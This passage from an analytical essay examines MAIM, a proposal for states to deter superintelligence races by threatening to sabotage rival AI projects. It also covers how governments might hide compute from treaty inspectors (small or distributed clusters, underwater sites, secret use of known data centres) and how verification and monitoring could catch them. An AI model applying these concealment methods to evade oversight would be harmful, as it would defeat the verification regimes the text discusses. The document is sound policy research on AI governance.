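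Under MAD, neither side dares to strike first because the other could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker in retaliation. A state following MAIM would instead act before its rival had the dangerous capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly compare MAIM to what they call the American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, although the 2025 attack was, strictly speaking, preventive.

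Iran is a closer parallel to the proposal than mutual assured destruction (MAD) is, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which Iran lacked when it was attacked.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including clear attribution of an attack and retaliatory forces that can survive one, and find that each is missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need several of these. A state can fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it, and the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike because it acts without waiting for one. This answers the objections about attribution and retaliation, but not those about two other features on the list, a clear line that the enemy must not cross and the ability to see when it has crossed it.

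### Visible and vulnerable data centers

MAIM requires that states be able to find and disrupt a rival's project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. As for disruption, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

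A state could still try to bury its data centers. This would take three to five times as long as building them above ground, according to the 2025 proposal. If an ordinary large data center takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. AI changes every few months, so the state might lose its lead in that time, and rivals could interfere during construction.

The authors want to preserve this vulnerability, because a project that nobody could stop would give rivals a reason to attack early. They propose several measures:

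- States would agree not to harden their AI projects against sabotage.
- They would build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.
- They would tell each other which activities they consider intolerable and how they would respond.
- They would allow inspections, eventually with the help of AI verifiers that could check what a data center was doing without revealing its secrets to the other side.

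The first of these would require a state to leave some of its most valuable infrastructure exposed to its main rival, and the same weaknesses could let in thieves or terrorists. The AI verifiers did not exist when they were proposed. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification as promising but still at an early stage.

Some of the vulnerability may also be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread training over many sites or move it after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in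 one of its systems. Such capabilities make the proposal's assumption that espionage is easy more plausible for now, though leading developers could use the same systems to secure their own networks.

### Can rivals see how far a project has got?

Finding a data center does not reveal how close its owner is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why states would struggle to judge this:

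- Chips, computing power and data centers are incomplete measures of progress, because better algorithms can partly replace them.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once.
- Spying is itself provocative, since a government that gets inside a rival's laboratory to monitor it can also steal from it.

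His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. The release surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Their surprise shows that intelligence agencies can misjudge a rival's efficiency, but DeepSeek did not overtake the American companies, so the case is weaker evidence that a state could reach superintelligence unnoticed.

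Arnold also thinks the United States and China would not be equally able to monitor each other's AI projects. American companies have been easier to spy on, while China's laboratories have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models.

The Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting a new AI system with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. A new AI system would leave no trace comparable to the radioactive particles that American and British aircraft collected on paper filters after that explosion. Some senior American officials did not want to believe even that evidence.

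Arnold distinguishes two errors. A state might mistake a rival's new national cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack it needlessly, or it might overlook a real race until too late. Some invented numbers show how common the first error could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is secretly racing. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if it is, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

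0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two alarms in three would be false, even with fairly good intelligence. Agencies could reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence, but they would then miss more real races.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that racing to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. In their view, frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacks anyway, and inspections and agreed limits would at least give them better information.

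This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the whole problem. But MAIM also encourages states to prepare attacks and announce what would trigger them, which could make a false alarm more dangerous. Whether MAIM helps therefore depends largely on whether the inspections happen.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, criticized the proposal in a 2025 essay. According to Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They also argued that if each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

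The number of targets depends on the attack's purpose. Stopping one project might require disabling only a few data centers, at least while frontier AI remains concentrated in large ones. But if the developer could move its work to other data centers, the attacker would have to disable those too, and the RAND figure would become more relevant.

The RAND researchers also ask why a state would give up its project for fear of losing it. If it stops, it has no project. If it continues and a rival sabotages the project, it is not much worse off. A simple calculation shows when this objection works. Let G be the gain from reaching superintelligence first, L the loss if the attempt fails and p the chance of success. Compared with not trying, an attempt pays on average if

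p > L / (G + L)

Suppose the gain from success, G, is 20 times the cost of the project. If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, its loss, L, is 1, and the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 5 percent. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time to deter the state. If the state also expects punishment equal to ten times the project's cost, L rises to 11 and the threshold to about 35 percent. The threat could then deter the state even if sabotage worked only two times in three.

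Abecassis makes the same point using deterrence theory, which distinguishes denial (persuading an opponent that its effort will fail) from punishment (threatening it with further harm). He thinks sabotage would usually only delay an AI project, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

As evidence, he notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. He also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach. In war games he joined, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. A few war games are weak evidence, and their results partly reflect what the designers assumed about sabotage.

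Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money on protection. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have strong evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected a robust response.

Hardening is doubtful evidence of intentions, though, because a state has good reason to protect any valuable project that its rivals have threatened, whether it is a nuclear plant or an AI project.

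Governments may also find the threat too extreme to make. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. The RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that opinion will change as officials understand the stakes. They say MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers need no new doctrine to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it. This makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder quite credible, but it does little to show that threats of missile strikes are credible.

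The target could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would run a grave risk if it attacked American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a vague threat can deter. But if those warnings have kept other states from attacking the American power grid, they might also deter sabotage of American AI projects, so the example supports the critics at least as well as it supports MAIM.

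### Where to draw the line

A state threatening sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. Abecassis replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Some researchers think a recursion could move too fast for rivals to notice it and respond.

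An earlier line is hard to define, because AI companies improve general abilities. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Even a model's developers cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do, and they may find ways to make it much more capable after training. They can also hand over research to AI a little at a time, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of a recursion were arguably visible in the work AI coding agents did for AI engineers, though humans were still involved.

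Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. A state can leave the trigger vague, clarify it in talks and, if the talks fail, use a mild act of sabotage as a warning.

A vague line may well discourage a cautious government, but it is less useful against many private companies that each take a small step and don't expect that step to be the one that provokes an attack. It also makes the attacker's decision harder, because its leaders may disagree about when the line has been crossed.

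Inspections could support an earlier and clearer line, but Abecassis finds the reasoning circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but the threat is credible only if a state can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, which requires inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states would begin with their own spying and add verification later. That could work for lines that spies can check, such as the size of a data center, but it works less well for a recursion, which may look from outside like any other use of the same computers.

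Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. States could monitor these more easily, but they would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. They would also be threatening activities that governments and companies now carry out openly and on a huge scale.

### Is the prediction likely to come true?

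Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will practice MAIM from the recommendation that they should. He tests the prediction on a case in which the United States leads and China responds. It depends on three claims, each of which assumes that the previous ones are true:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | About 70% |
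| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, such a delay follows if just the first two claims are true, and the chance of that is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percentage points or so of that 42 percent cover the case in which China attacks and the United States presses on, which is probably the most dangerous one.

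These probabilities are one researcher's judgments, and lowering each by 10 points would reduce the result from 25 to 15 percent. Delaney also notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has less hope of competing in AI.

He thinks the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much it would help researchers to have extra time to make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one the United States dominates. People who agree about the strategy can therefore still disagree about whether to want it.

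### Vulnerability or resilience

RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM's ban on hardening. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and protect its AI infrastructure by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and on countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI development.

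Both sides of this debate draw on the Cold War. Mazarr says nuclear peace rested on weapons that could survive a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes routine. That is a fair reading of MAD, but missiles in a protected silo could not by themselves disarm the other side. If superintelligence could, a protected project would frighten rivals far more than a protected missile. The case for resilience is therefore strongest if Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually, while the possibility of a sudden leap favors keeping projects vulnerable.

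Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should put AI safety first, on its own and in cooperation with others, to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, there may still be time to agree on inspections before either side has a strong reason to attack.

Mazarr's plan is for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI projects while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

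## Could a state hide a superintelligence project?

A government that feared sabotage could try to hide three things from its rivals: a data center, what it uses a known data center for, or the capability of an unreleased model.

A hidden data center still needs chips, electricity and cooling, and these leave evidence wherever it is. Secret use of a known data center changes little that a satellite can see, so most of the evidence is in the computers' records and network traffic. The only evidence of an unreleased model's capability may be its test results and what the staff know.

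What a state would need to hide depends on whether an agreement limits AI development. Under such an agreement, a state that wants to cheat has to use undeclared computers or misuse declared ones. Without one, large data centers are legal and common, so the state can train its model in a known data center and keep the purpose and results secret.

### How large a hidden training run would be

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, though in a real training run it may manage only 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 of them running for 90 days would perform

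100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so hardware is easier to compare. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. If the power needs of leading clusters have kept growing on a trend that would reach 9,000 megawatts by mid-2030, the largest now needs roughly 900. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would then draw about a seventh as much power as the largest open one, and would have an even smaller fraction of its computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

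Even so, 130 megawatts is a lot to hide. It is about three times the heat output of the undeclared reactor that the Office of Technology Assessment thought infrared sensors should easily detect, and more than a thousand times the electricity used by a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

But many ordinary sites use comparable amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 megawatts, and it also has smelters, chip factories and paper mills. Analysts who found an unexplained load of 130 megawatts would still have to work out what it was for.

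### Counting the chips

A secret project would have trouble making its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Investigators can therefore try to trace chips from their production and sale.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden cluster could be, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They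 treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is loose because many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked into. A million H100s would draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces, so a state could hardly hide them all in one place. But a tenth of them would be enough for the training run calculated above.

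Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for very large facilities.

Smuggling is another gap in the accounts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations provide public evidence of nearly 300,000, which is less than half of the smuggled capacity if the median is right.

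Public records can sometimes reveal very small purchases. The research organization C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought as part of much larger contracts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of purchasing documents that the Chinese military published. Such records can give some indication of a purchase's purpose as well as its quantity, but a government can stop publishing them, and would be most likely to do so for a project it wanted to hide.

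Bloomberg News found that Chinese companies planned a data center complex in Xinjiang with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, none of Bloomberg's sources familiar with American smuggling investigations had known about the project. They doubted that any smuggling network could deliver 100,000 such chips to one place. Nvidia objected that a web page asking for restricted products was not a working data center. The episode shows that investigators can miss a very large plan, though it doesn't show that anyone could have carried it out unnoticed.

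Cooperating governments could trace far more chips than outsiders can. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to *AI 2040*, the project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips with the help of manufacturers' customer records.

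That is much higher than the 78 percent Epoch has traced to an owner, but Epoch worked from public information, while the scenario assumes that both governments open their companies' books to inspectors. A state that relies on espionage would probably do better than Epoch but worse than those inspectors.

### What satellites and power records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how small a data center would have to be to escape outsiders' notice. The table gives their judgments, along with the number of operations each cluster could perform in 90 days at 40 percent of full speed.

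| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in 90 days | Appearance | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ | A large industrial site | Good; difficult but not impossible to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Mostly good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 3 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
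| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | 3 × 10²³ | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a hidden AI cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only about 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. But the cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 chips looks like that of many other businesses.

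The 10-megawatt cutoff rests mainly on one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used an automated classifier to look for data centers in satellite images. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four misses are weak evidence, since even a method that found half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that nobody has studied deliberate concealment very thoroughly.

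Electricity records may expose a data center that looks ordinary from above, because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But these records are most useful to the government that controls the grid or to inspectors it has admitted. A rival would have to obtain them by spying, and they would not cover a site that generated its own power.

The table matters most for agreements with low limits on training compute. Of four proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the lowest limit in about a month. Satellites would therefore be least useful for enforcing that proposal, even though it would catch the largest number of dangerous projects.

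### Underground and underwater sites

Hendrycks and his colleagues consider it impractical to bury a large data center. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed instead. They estimate that the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, and the whole cluster, including servers and network equipment, about 150 megawatts.

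Existing submarine cables could deliver that much power, and seawater would cool the machines. But the largest module Microsoft tested in Project Natick, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kilowatts. A project of this size would need more than 600 such modules.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a large AI cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which they could not do inside a sealed capsule. A government could install many spares, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

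Teague and colleagues doubt that satellites could detect the heat, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but it would be hard to tell what was making the noise. Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables.

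Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is less likely than an underground one or a data center disguised as another industry. Many of their figures on existing underwater data centers come from companies or the press, but their evidence for the repair problem is better because Meta published its failure records.

### Many small clusters and better algorithms

A state might also spread a training run over many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers someone who secretly collects thousands of chips in groups too small to require reporting. No single site would then use as much power or cooling as a large data center. Training across distant sites is usually less efficient because the chips must exchange large amounts of data over slower connections, but researchers are making it more efficient.

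Splitting a project across many sites adds locations that somebody could discover, and the project still has to buy just as many chips. Suppose a project used 1,000 sites with 100 chips each, and each site had a 0.1 percent chance of discovery, independently of the others. The chance that someone would find at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But 100 chips in a room are weak evidence of a superintelligence project, and the owner could offer an innocent explanation. Investigators would have to connect many such sites to recognize the project.

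Better algorithms also make detection harder, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount fell by two thirds every year, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. That would move the project from the top of the table nearly to the third row.

This makes it easier to hide a project that only has to reach today's level. But a state that wants to overtake its rivals has to keep up with their progress too. Small experiments do not always show what will work in a large model, so a secret project may still need a large cluster to test its best ideas.

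Research can be much harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". An agreement that limited only large data centers could therefore leave much algorithmic progress unrestricted.

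### Insiders and an AI workforce

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether states and companies are obeying restrictions on AI research. Eight target covert projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared their work, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three are meant to prevent dangerous AI systems and methods from spreading. He chose them from a larger set and ranked them informally by cost and benefit, so the list surveys options without showing that they work. He says five of them are not verification in the usual sense.

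Scher's first suggestion for exposing covert projects is to offer whistleblowers rewards, and to grant them and their families asylum. The rewards would be modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

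Human sources are promising because few people can contribute to frontier AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. An intelligence agency could watch for well-known researchers who change jobs or stop publishing, and an insider could explain the purpose of a building that satellites had already found.

This advantage may fade as AI systems take over research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one. People on a secret project face confinement and interrogation, and some may resent this enough to leak information. AI systems can do the same work without visiting family or changing employers.

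But replacing people with AI systems requires more computing, which makes the project easier to find in other ways. A state might manage with a few dozen trusted people but need tens of thousands more chips. Whether this helps it hide the project depends on whether its rivals have better spies or better records of where chips go.

### Secret use of a known data center

Satellite images can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run AI systems that do research. Outsiders may not even know who is using the data center, because AI companies often rent computers under confidential contracts.

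Inspectors could learn much more from inside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a combination of resident inspectors, sealed cameras, security features in the chips, and separate devices that measure power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it produced the same results. If they still had doubts, they could shut the chips down. Because these checks work in different ways, an evader would have to defeat several at once.

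*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring all data that enters or leaves an AI cluster. Optical splitters would copy the signals on the cluster's cables, and inspectors could later compare the recorded traffic with the work the operator had declared. A separate gateway would remove messages hidden in the timing or form of the signals. The operator might still run undeclared work inside the cluster but would find it very hard to get the results out through the monitored cables. The gateway is only a design so far, though a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

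*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort. This conclusion is more persuasive because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Cost is unlikely to be the main barrier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

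All these methods require the host government's consent. In the early stage of MAIM, before any inspections, a rival would have to rely on espionage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a powerful state might combine hacking and recruited insiders with analysis of a data center's power use and electromagnetic emissions. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions one attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data center. This account, which came from interviews with unnamed officials and operators, makes successful spying plausible but does not show that the thieves learned what the company's best model could do.

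### The capability of an unreleased model

Rivals can test a model once a company releases it, but if the company keeps it for internal use, they have to rely on leaks, theft or the company's own statements. In April, Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was unavailable for outside testing. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that month that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

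ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a scenario in which a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors about it. American analysts would then have trouble judging whether China had caught up, even with photographs of every Chinese data center.

Hidden capability is the hardest of the three to detect, because it does not have to involve new buildings, purchases or large training runs. Developers can improve a finished model with further training or better tools. A government might copy a private company's model, improve it and keep the new version to itself. The number of chips it had would still limit how many copies it could run, but counting them would give little indication of how capable each copy was.

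Some indirect signs might remain. Scher suggests testing an organization's models for unexplained gains in ability, which could reveal that it had used a forbidden method. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that companies extend their safety policies to models they use only internally. It suggests this could lead to partnerships in which, for example, companies are transparent about such models and the government gives them access to energy and better security in return. These ideas would work best with cooperative companies. A secret government project could keep both its model and its test results from inspectors.

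Even with accurate test results, a rival might not know when to act. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that AI has no equally clear signal of danger. It compares the situation to a nuclear standoff in which the only warning is a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Stealing a model could therefore settle how well it performs on a test but leave governments arguing about whether it could soon design a superintelligence.

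### How long a project might stay hidden

The AI Futures Project focuses more on how long a covert project would need than on how long it would stay secret. Its scenario assumes that by the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them used for AI research. In this scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, or about half a percent as much computing as all open AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

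That calculation depends on the secret project gaining little from others' discoveries. The scenario requires AI developers to publish nearly all their research, which would also inform the secret project. Its planners try to limit this by slowing algorithmic progress and relying mostly on additional chips, which a covert project cannot copy. If algorithms improved faster than planned, a decade could be an overestimate.

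Secrecy is much more useful to a project that needs one year than to one that needs ten. If rivals have a 20 percent chance of discovering a covert project in any given year, it has an 80 percent chance of staying secret for one year, 33 percent for five years and 11 percent for ten. The 20 percent is invented, but the chance of staying secret falls in the same way with any constant annual risk.

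The long estimate also applies only where an agreement has put nearly all chips under inspection. In an open race, a state could use its known data centers instead of relying on a small hidden share of its chips. It would need to conceal only its progress, possibly for a short time. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, while Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that effective inspections were still a few years away.

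## What the nuclear cases imply for AI deterrence

Four patterns recur in the nuclear cases:

- Threatened states moved their work out of sight.
- Insiders often revealed what a site was for.
- Attackers acted on incomplete knowledge.
- Strikes left inspectors with less access than before.

Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, so all four patterns could recur. But AI projects differ from nuclear programs in ways that could weaken or change these patterns.

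| | Nuclear cases | A contest over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to retaliate | Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons | The United States and China both have them |
| Ordinary use of the site | Some plants had a civilian purpose, but all were unusual | Most large data centers serve paying customers |
| What an attack can destroy | The plant and sometimes the material | Buildings and chips, but not copies of a model kept elsewhere |
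| Speed | Years to build a plant and produce material | New capabilities every few months |
| Openness | Governments kept most of the sensitive work secret | Companies publish research, release models and announce new sites |

An attack may not eliminate a trained model, because its owner can store copies of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in several places. A thief can also copy the weights without removing the originals, so inspectors cannot detect the theft by checking what is left, as they could with uranium. But running a model at scale takes many chips, and bombs can destroy chips as easily as centrifuges.

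### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers

Iran attacked commercial data centers in the first days of the 2026 war. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage. Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the affected cloud services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS told customers to expect a prolonged recovery.

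On 15 September, more than six months later, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The drones may not explain all of Bahrain's downtime. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the site months after the first attack, and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed". AWS gave no date for reopening either location.

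DefenseScoop describes the drone attacks on Amazon data centers as part of Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli offensive, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Because the attacks were not preventive strikes on an AI project, they are weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop one. They are much better evidence that data centers are fragile, since the drones disabled some of them for at least half a year.

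Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI developer with a saved copy of its model could try this too, but might need tens of thousands of spare chips. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

### Would states move AI work out of sight?

The UAE has responded to Iranian attacks much as a threatened nuclear state might. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI data center project, one of the largest outside the United States, because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace a single ten-square-mile campus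 near Abu Dhabi. The government is also considering underground construction, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026).

This is the best evidence that the first pattern carries over to AI. About six months and an attack on other companies' buildings were enough to change the plan. Mazarr recommends similar protection for American AI infrastructure, including concealment.

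The UAE chose to disperse and harden its data centers rather than hide them, though the new design is so far only a plan reported by unnamed sources. The project has American partners and needs customers, and nobody could hide 5 gigawatts of computing. Iraq hid its enrichment work after 1981 because it had few other ways to protect the work, whereas the United States and China can threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who bombs their data centers.

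A major power under threat would therefore probably hide what happens inside its data centers before it tried to hide the buildings. It could tell a company to stop publishing research and keep its best models for internal use. This would be much cheaper and faster than digging a tunnel, and satellites could not photograph the change.

### Would insiders reveal a project's purpose?

Insiders should matter even more for AI than they did for nuclear programs. Once inspectors had seen the transformers at Tarmiya, they could rule out centrifuges, but they could not rule out a superintelligence project by looking at the equipment in a data center. Someone who works there may be the only source on what the chips are doing. AI researchers also change employers often, and many began their careers in a field that publishes its results. An insider could bring out a copy of the model, which would be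 better evidence than any defector from a nuclear program could carry.

The main difficulty is checking what insiders say. Inspectors could check the Iraqi engineer's account of the calutrons against magnets and transformers. An AI researcher who says a model will soon be able to design its successors is making a forecast that other researchers with the same information may dispute. Governments that already fear a rival might believe such a claim too easily, as American analysts believed Curveball.

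Insiders may also come forward too late. The Iranian laptop documents arrived about a year after most of the work had stopped, and a year's delay would be much more serious in AI. Spies already inside a laboratory could report faster, but a rival would have to recruit them before it knew which laboratory mattered.

### Would attackers act on incomplete knowledge?

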